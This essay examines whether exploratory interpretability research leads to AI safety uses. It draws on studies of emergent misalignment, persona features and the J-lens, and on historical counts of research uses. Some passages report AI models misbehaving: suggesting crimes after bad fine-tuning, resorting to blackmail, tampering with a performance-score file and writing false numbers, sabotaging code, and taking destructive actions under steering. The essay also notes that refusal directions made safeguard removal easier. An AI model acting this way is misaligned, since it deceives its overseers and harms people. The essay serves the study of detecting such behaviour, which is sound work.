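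Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues found another problem with characters by observing model behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code adapted from work by Hubinger's team, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain emergent misalignment. They first reproduced it by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

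The team then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 features whose average strength on 44 test questions had increased most. They added each one to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave, and ended up with ten that caused misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted. The strongest, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text and to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Several of the others related to sarcasm.

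This suggests an explanation. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains and jokers who would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate those characters, because imitating them makes the advice more likely, and the model picks up their other habits too.

Wang and colleagues also proposed using such features as an early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in their study from the rest. It was already substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although those models scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Misalignment showed up on the tests only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% on the main misalignment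 test.

The result at 5% is weaker evidence than it looks. The team trained a separate model on each mixture of data, so they never saw a raised reading followed by bad behaviour in the same model, and the reading could equally be a false alarm. The cheating model is a better example because it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight in other tests.

OpenAI's researchers didn't need the feature to repair a model either. Further training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to restore the insecure coder almost completely. Reading the chains of thought would also have provided a clue, since some misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in theirs. Still, the team made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions, and became more optimistic about SAEs. They acknowledged that the audit had been fairly easy, because they already knew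 what the bad behaviour was, could measure it easily, and had only a brief period of training to examine.

Two papers from 2026 support the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists, because a feature found by examining a misaligned model might only be an effect of the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models. By steering single features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

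Anthropic has since monitored its models in much the way OpenAI's team proposed. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, three months later, Anthropic's researchers noticed that a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters had weakened during training, which they took as a sign of real improvement. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the company's assessment, an automated system used SAE features for deception, reward hacking and similar concepts to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts. These features are different from OpenAI's toxic persona feature, so they show that the general approach is in use but not that anyone relies on that particular feature.

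The researchers set out to explain, detect and reduce the misalignment, so the use was planned. They did not expect a feature associated with fictional villains to explain why a model trained on bad car advice would suggest robbing a bank. Under Yaqub's scheme this is Mertonian, since they made progress on their chosen problem by an unexpected route.

### Names a model recognises

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, supervised by Google DeepMind's team, were using SAEs to study hallucination, in which a model confidently states invented facts. They "stumbled across" features that seemed to be active only when a prompt named a person or thing the model knew facts about, and others that seemed to be active only when it named one the model didn't. They could steer with these features to make a model invent facts about an unfamiliar name instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance when asked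 a simple question.

The second result is notable because Obeso and Ferrando had searched for features connected with familiar names, not with refusing to answer, and the features they found also affected refusals. Without that background, the result might seem less impressive, since many steering vectors would disrupt a model's willingness to say "I don't know".

Developers could use such features to warn people when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, but Google DeepMind's team does not claim that anyone has done so. The team values the finding more as evidence that SAEs can reveal unexpected things than for what it adds to the understanding of hallucination. The research had a safety-relevant aim from the start. The discovery was accidental, and its use has not gone beyond a demonstration.

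### Words a model has not written

The most recent case, from July 2026, began with global workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialised systems in the human brain work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that the other systems can read. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits a version of the theory by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with inspiring much of the research.

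People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so Anthropic's researchers looked for activations that a model could put into words. The full study is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises it. The researchers used a tool called the J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the activation direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes with each input. A researcher can then list the words whose directions are active, even if the model never writes them.

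When researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the word "spider" was active inside the model, though it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Only a few dozen such words are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, a model can still write fluently and recall facts, but it fails almost completely at multi-step reasoning.

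In the first of three safety applications that Anthropic describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a motive and an opportunity for blackmail. The words "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar words, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. This agrees with the earlier steering result, which came from a different method, although the same company ran both experiments.

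In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The J-lens showed "manipulation" active as the model wrote the false numbers. The edit was visible in the transcript, but the J-lens added evidence about whether it was an innocent mistake. The scenario came from Anthropic's pre-release audit of the model, but it is unclear whether the auditors used the J-lens at the time or researchers applied it later.

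The third application is the most useful to auditors. Anthropic's researchers examined a model organism trained in a way that led it to sabotage code. On ordinary coding requests, where its output looked unremarkable, the words "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" were active as it began to answer. None of them was active in an unmodified model. But the flaw was planted, so the warning about defection probes applies here too.

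The theory came from research on human consciousness, so its use in safety is unplanned at the first grade, like that of Olshausen and Field's study of vision. Anthropic's question was closer to basic science than most of the company's work described so far, but the company was already auditing its models' internals, and its researchers tested the answer on safety problems in the same study.

Another exploratory result may matter for safety later. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same third-party summary as *Section 4b*, reports that Anthropic derived emotion vectors from stories about characters feeling particular emotions. Steering Claude Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative emotions reduced them. A developer who wanted a cheerful assistant might not have thought to check whether cheerfulness made it more destructive.

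### Curiosity inside safety teams

Almost everyone who made these discoveries already worked on AI safety. They were often free to choose what to try next, but they were exploring models and behaviour they expected to matter. The main exceptions are Dehaene and his colleagues, and the people who edited portraits to add smiles.

These cases give limited support to Richard's argument that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. In most of them, someone had identified the use beforehand, and in Lu's case the team identified it soon after the discovery. However, the field is too young to contain a use that took fifty years to appear, and anyone who looks for safety uses will mostly find people who care about safety.

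The pragmatic view fits these cases better. Lu's team, Obeso and Ferrando, and the J-lens researchers all explored first and then tested their findings on a concrete task, roughly as Google DeepMind's team recommends. But DeepMind's time limit is two weeks with one two-week extension, about a month in total, so a strict supervisor might have stopped Lu's project before the team found anything.

Google DeepMind's team counts access to new models among the advantages of Lindsey's group. That access was essential for the audit of Sonnet 4.5, since no outsider could have steered the model before its release. It was much less important in the other cases. Lu's team worked on models that anyone can download, Turner's maze network was tiny, and researchers outside OpenAI studied emergent misalignment in open models, some with only half a billion parameters, at about the same time as Wang's team.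 The group's other advantage, good judgement, is harder to assess because people usually infer it from success.

Most of these cases are still demonstrations, so the sceptics are right that their reach is limited. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is evidence against the sceptics, because steering revealed misconduct that the ordinary tests had missed, and the company could act on what it learned. But the researchers needed little more than a subtraction between two prompts, so the audit is also evidence against the view that safety has to wait for a deep understanding of how models work.

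## Findings without a use, harmful uses, and the difficulty of counting

The cases so far are findings that proved useful for safety, or at least looked promising. A laboratory can't use them to estimate how likely its next piece of exploratory research is to be useful. The best-known cases became known because they proved useful, and each history starts from a use and works back to whatever came before it. Nobody knows how many other findings there were.

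Other fields have the same problem. NCSES, the US government's centre for statistics on science and engineering, notes in a study of failed products that academic case studies of commercial successes are common, while coverage of failures is rarer, so its researchers had to rely mainly on press reports. In interpretability, a team may announce a disappointment, as Google DeepMind's did when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but nobody announces that a finding has gone unused.

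### Eight successes and three totals

If, for example, eight interpretability findings later had an unplanned safety use, the success rate would depend on how many findings there were in total.

| Findings in total | Share with a safety use | Findings per use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 4% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 125 |

Suppose also that one in ten projects aimed at a specific safety problem produces something people use. Exploratory research then does four times as well as aimed research if there are 20 findings in total, less than half as well if there are 200, and less than a tenth as well if there are 1,000. Chance adds much less uncertainty than not knowing the total. If we knew the total was 200, eight successes would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 8%, a fourfold range, while the totals in the table differ by a factor of fifty.

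The total also depends on what counts as one finding. The OpenAI team that discovered the "toxic persona" feature picked ten features out of 2.1 million. This could count as one finding with a use, ten findings with uses, or 2.1 million findings, nearly all without a use. The age of a finding also matters. Linear probes, for example, would have counted as a finding without a safety use for years after 2016. If most of the 1,000 findings are recent, 0.8% is too low an estimate of the share that will eventually be useful.

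Tracing uses back to their origins can also mislead, even when every count is correct. Suppose eight of ten safety uses came from exploratory research and two came from targeted projects. Exploration then accounts for 80% of the uses. But if researchers made 1,000 exploratory findings and ran only 20 targeted projects, the success rates are 0.8% and 10%, so a targeted project was over twelve times as likely as an exploratory finding to lead to a use. A laboratory choosing its next project needs these rates, which can't be calculated from the 80% alone.

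### Weapons and the research behind them

In 1965 the US Department of Defense began tracing its weapons back to the research that had made them possible. The final report is *Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of specialists compared 20 recent systems, including a submarine-launched missile, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft, with the older equipment they replaced. For each improvement, the teams looked for the "events" behind it, each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They had about three months per system and considered only research done since the Second World War. They documented 710 events, and according to the report, a longer search would have found more.

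Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, summarised the results in the journal *Science* in 1967. They classified 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly 95% were responses to a recognised defence need, and only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, which is research with no particular application in view.

The method left out much of the relevant science because the teams credited only what was new since the previous system. Newton's laws, for example, were not credited because a missile and its successor both depend on them. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that they had not analysed this shared science, and that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They suggested that undirected science mostly reaches engineers as general theories or through handbooks and university courses.

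The method also gave every event the same weight. Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, objected to this. The transistor counted as one event, just as a minor component did, although it changed what almost any later weapon could do.

The project's other findings are more informative about interpretability than the 0.3% figure. The most widely used science included information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants and transistor technology. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew the engineers' problems well. The safety teams that discovered the Assistant Axis and the J-lens worked in much the same way. Results also reached their users largely through personal contact, which fits the short distances in most of the recent interpretability cases. But some important contributions came from researchers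 whose peers disagreed with their approach and who had to find funding elsewhere. This is a good reason not to let a single committee decide which research looks promising.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also compared results with spending, which is a step towards a success rate. Between 1946 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If every dollar had been equally productive, about 40% of the knowledge used in the weapons would have come from those other sources. The office put the actual figure at 5%, but it credited the department with research that defence companies paid for out of earlier contracts, while presumably counting the same companies' spending in the $6 billion. The department directly funded more than 85% of the new knowledge, so the others'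 share was closer to 15%. The department's share of the knowledge was still larger than its share of the spending, as expected when all the uses are weapons.

### The National Science Foundation's reply

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study in response. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way to study unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). The researchers sorted the events leading to each innovation into non-mission research (done for the sake of knowledge), mission-oriented research, and development. They went back as far as the 1850s and stopped when each innovation appeared. The history of ferrites, for example, begins with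 crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the computers of the early 1950s.

About 70% of the events were non-mission research, which peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The usual explanation for the conflict with Project Hindsight is that the Defense Department looked back only about 20 years.

Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and about 70% of those had already happened 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would leave 21 of them. If all 30 of the other events remained, the non-mission share would fall to 41%. If 38% of those 30 also dropped out, which is the figure for mission-oriented research, the share would be 53%. By this rough calculation, the time limit lowers the share substantially but cannot by itself bring it anywhere near 0.3%.

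Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what the two groups studied and how they classified it. Hindsight covered improved versions of existing weapons, where most of the basic science was old, while the foundation's researchers chose new innovations. Each of the foundation's teams classified its own events with less detailed rules than Hindsight's, and the same work on a new material might count as non-mission research in one study and technology in the other. The foundation's teams also left out engineering done after the innovation. For the Minuteman II missile, which Hindsight studied, about 60% of events occurred after development had begun.

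Both sponsors had a stake in the answer. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported that an early version of the Hindsight findings called the contribution of recent undirected research very small. The foundation and the federal Office of Science and Technology expressed concern, and the published version instead stated that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need.

### Ten advances in medicine

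Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps tried a similar exercise in medicine in 1976. Speaking of Research, an advocacy group that supports animal research, describes their method in *In defense of “The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science”* (2010). They took the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine from the previous 30 years. With consultants' help, they examined 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 essential to those advances. They found that 41% of the essential articles had no clinical aim when written, and that 62% of key articles came from basic research.

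The 41% and 62% figures are easy to confuse, but only the 41% is about planning. If both refer to the same articles, at least 21% must have been both basic and clinically oriented, meaning that researchers studied how something worked because they hoped to help patients. Anthropic's research on features belongs in the equivalent group in AI safety. The 41% is therefore the better figure to cite for the claim that the best uses are unplanned, even though it is smaller.

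Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *Basic research and health*, tried to check the 1976 study's result using five advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. They surveyed experts to choose the advances and used bibliographic databases to trace the research behind them. Allowing for a time lag of about 17 years, they could describe only between 2% and 21% of that research as basic. They also judged that the 1976 study, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. The different field and method could account for some of the gap, so the new figures don't directly refute the earlier 62%, but they are a good reason not to apply it to other kinds of research.

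All four groups worked backwards from successes, so even if they had agreed on the percentage, a funder could not have used it to compare the two kinds of research, just as a funder could not use the 80% in the invented example.

### Better architectures and weaker safeguards

A count of safety uses also leaves out every other use. In his August 2025 essay, Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, such as H3 and Based. A transformer's attention heads can look back at every earlier token, but a state space model keeps a running summary of fixed size. It therefore needs less compute on long texts but is worse at recovering an exact word from much earlier. Induction heads recover earlier words, so researchers who know how much transformers rely on them also know what another architecture needs to do.

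Olsson and colleagues did not give a better architecture as a reason for studying induction heads, but their experiments came close to producing one. A small change to the attention heads made two-layer models learn in context sooner. Designers of the new architectures may not have needed the finding, because they could perhaps have noticed the same weakness by testing a state space model on copying tasks, without looking inside a transformer.

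Potts gives other examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for explaining an image classifier's decisions and used it to find a better classifier. Later, close study of how transformers represent word order contributed to models that can handle very long texts. Potts thinks the list could be very long. He had no safety successes to list, so on his account interpretability had by then done more to improve models than to make them safe. He counts the improvements in the field's favour, wants more of them, and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

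His list has the same weakness as the safety cases, since he too picked successes. He also counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the list longer. Whether the improvements are harmful depends on one's view of AI progress. People who think capabilities are advancing too fast for safety research to keep up will consider a more efficient architecture harmful. Others will point out that it makes models cheaper for everyone, including safety researchers.

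Another case leaves less room for disagreement. Researchers found that a chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in its activations, and this finding made it easier to remove the safeguards from models with public weights.

### Whether to publish

Some safety researchers worry about publishing basic insights because those insights can also help people build more capable models. Findings about safeguards carry a more direct risk, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. But withholding these findings can also do harm. A developer who doesn't know that a safeguard is fragile may release a model that should have stayed private, and outside researchers can't check or improve on work they haven't seen. Secrecy also gains little time if others are likely to make the same discovery soon.

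One compromise is to tell affected developers first, as security researchers often do when they find a flaw in software. This works well for a company that runs its model on its own computers and can change it, but it doesn't protect copies that other people already have. Another compromise is to apply interpretability only to narrow systems, such as a model trained to find patterns in scientific data. But methods developed on a narrow system might also work on a general one.

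The case for reviewing findings before publication depends on whether anyone can foresee their uses. If Richard is right that people can almost never foresee the uses of the most important breakthroughs, reviewers would miss many of the most important harmful uses. Review is more promising if most uses are like the recent ones in safety, which researchers usually had in mind beforehand or recognised soon afterwards.

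Of the two examples above, the use of refusal research was much easier to foresee. A reviewer could easily have guessed that an explanation of refusal would help people remove it, but not that induction heads, found in a study of two-layer toy transformers, would help the designers of a different architecture. However, developers most need to hear about the kind of finding that leads to the more foreseeable harm, so foreseeing that harm doesn't settle whether to publish.

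### Counting forwards

A fair count would start with findings chosen before anyone knows which will be useful. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that building evaluation into a research programme from the outset can avoid many problems. When researchers publish an interpretability finding, they could list the uses they expect, though they would be tempted to list every use they can imagine. Asking them to give each use a probability, and later scoring those probabilities for accuracy, would discourage this.

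In a study for the National Science Foundation, the research institute SRI International worked forward from engineering research grants made between 1968 and 1977, looking for patents that had resulted from the funded work and were issued to the grant holders between 1975 and 1982. This design can give a success rate because it also counts the grants that led to no patent. But a patent is only one kind of use, and research funded in 1977 had just five years to produce one.

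Researchers have also started from medical research grants and looked for patents that cite the resulting articles. A similar study of interpretability could look for citations in safety papers and in the system cards that companies publish with their models. These citations would be better evidence that a finding was noticed than that later work depended on it. For example, Anthropic's paper on its misuse monitors cites Alain and Bengio's work, but the monitors probably didn't need it.

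A more careful study might draw 200 findings at random from papers published in the same year and follow each for five years. Readers who did not know what happened next would judge from each paper whether its authors had named a safety use. If the true success rate were 4%, about eight of the findings would have a use by the end. But 200 is too few to compare two kinds of research. A study would need about 550 findings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 4% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level. The total of 1,100 is more than seven findings for each full-time researcher in the field, if Goodfire's 2025 estimate of fewer than 150 researchers is right.

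The study would also have to match each exploratory project with an aimed project that began in the same year and had a similar team, budget and access to models. Otherwise, researchers might credit exploration with the benefits of early access to a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5. They should also compare results per month of work, because a two-week exploration and a two-year programme may each produce one paper.

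Matching can't remove every difference, since supervisors may give the most freedom to the researchers they trust most. A large laboratory could avoid this by selecting projects it was equally willing to fund, then deciding at random which teams had to adopt a proxy task at the start and which could explore freely. After several years, assessors who did not know which group each team was in would count the uses of each project's findings, including the harmful ones.
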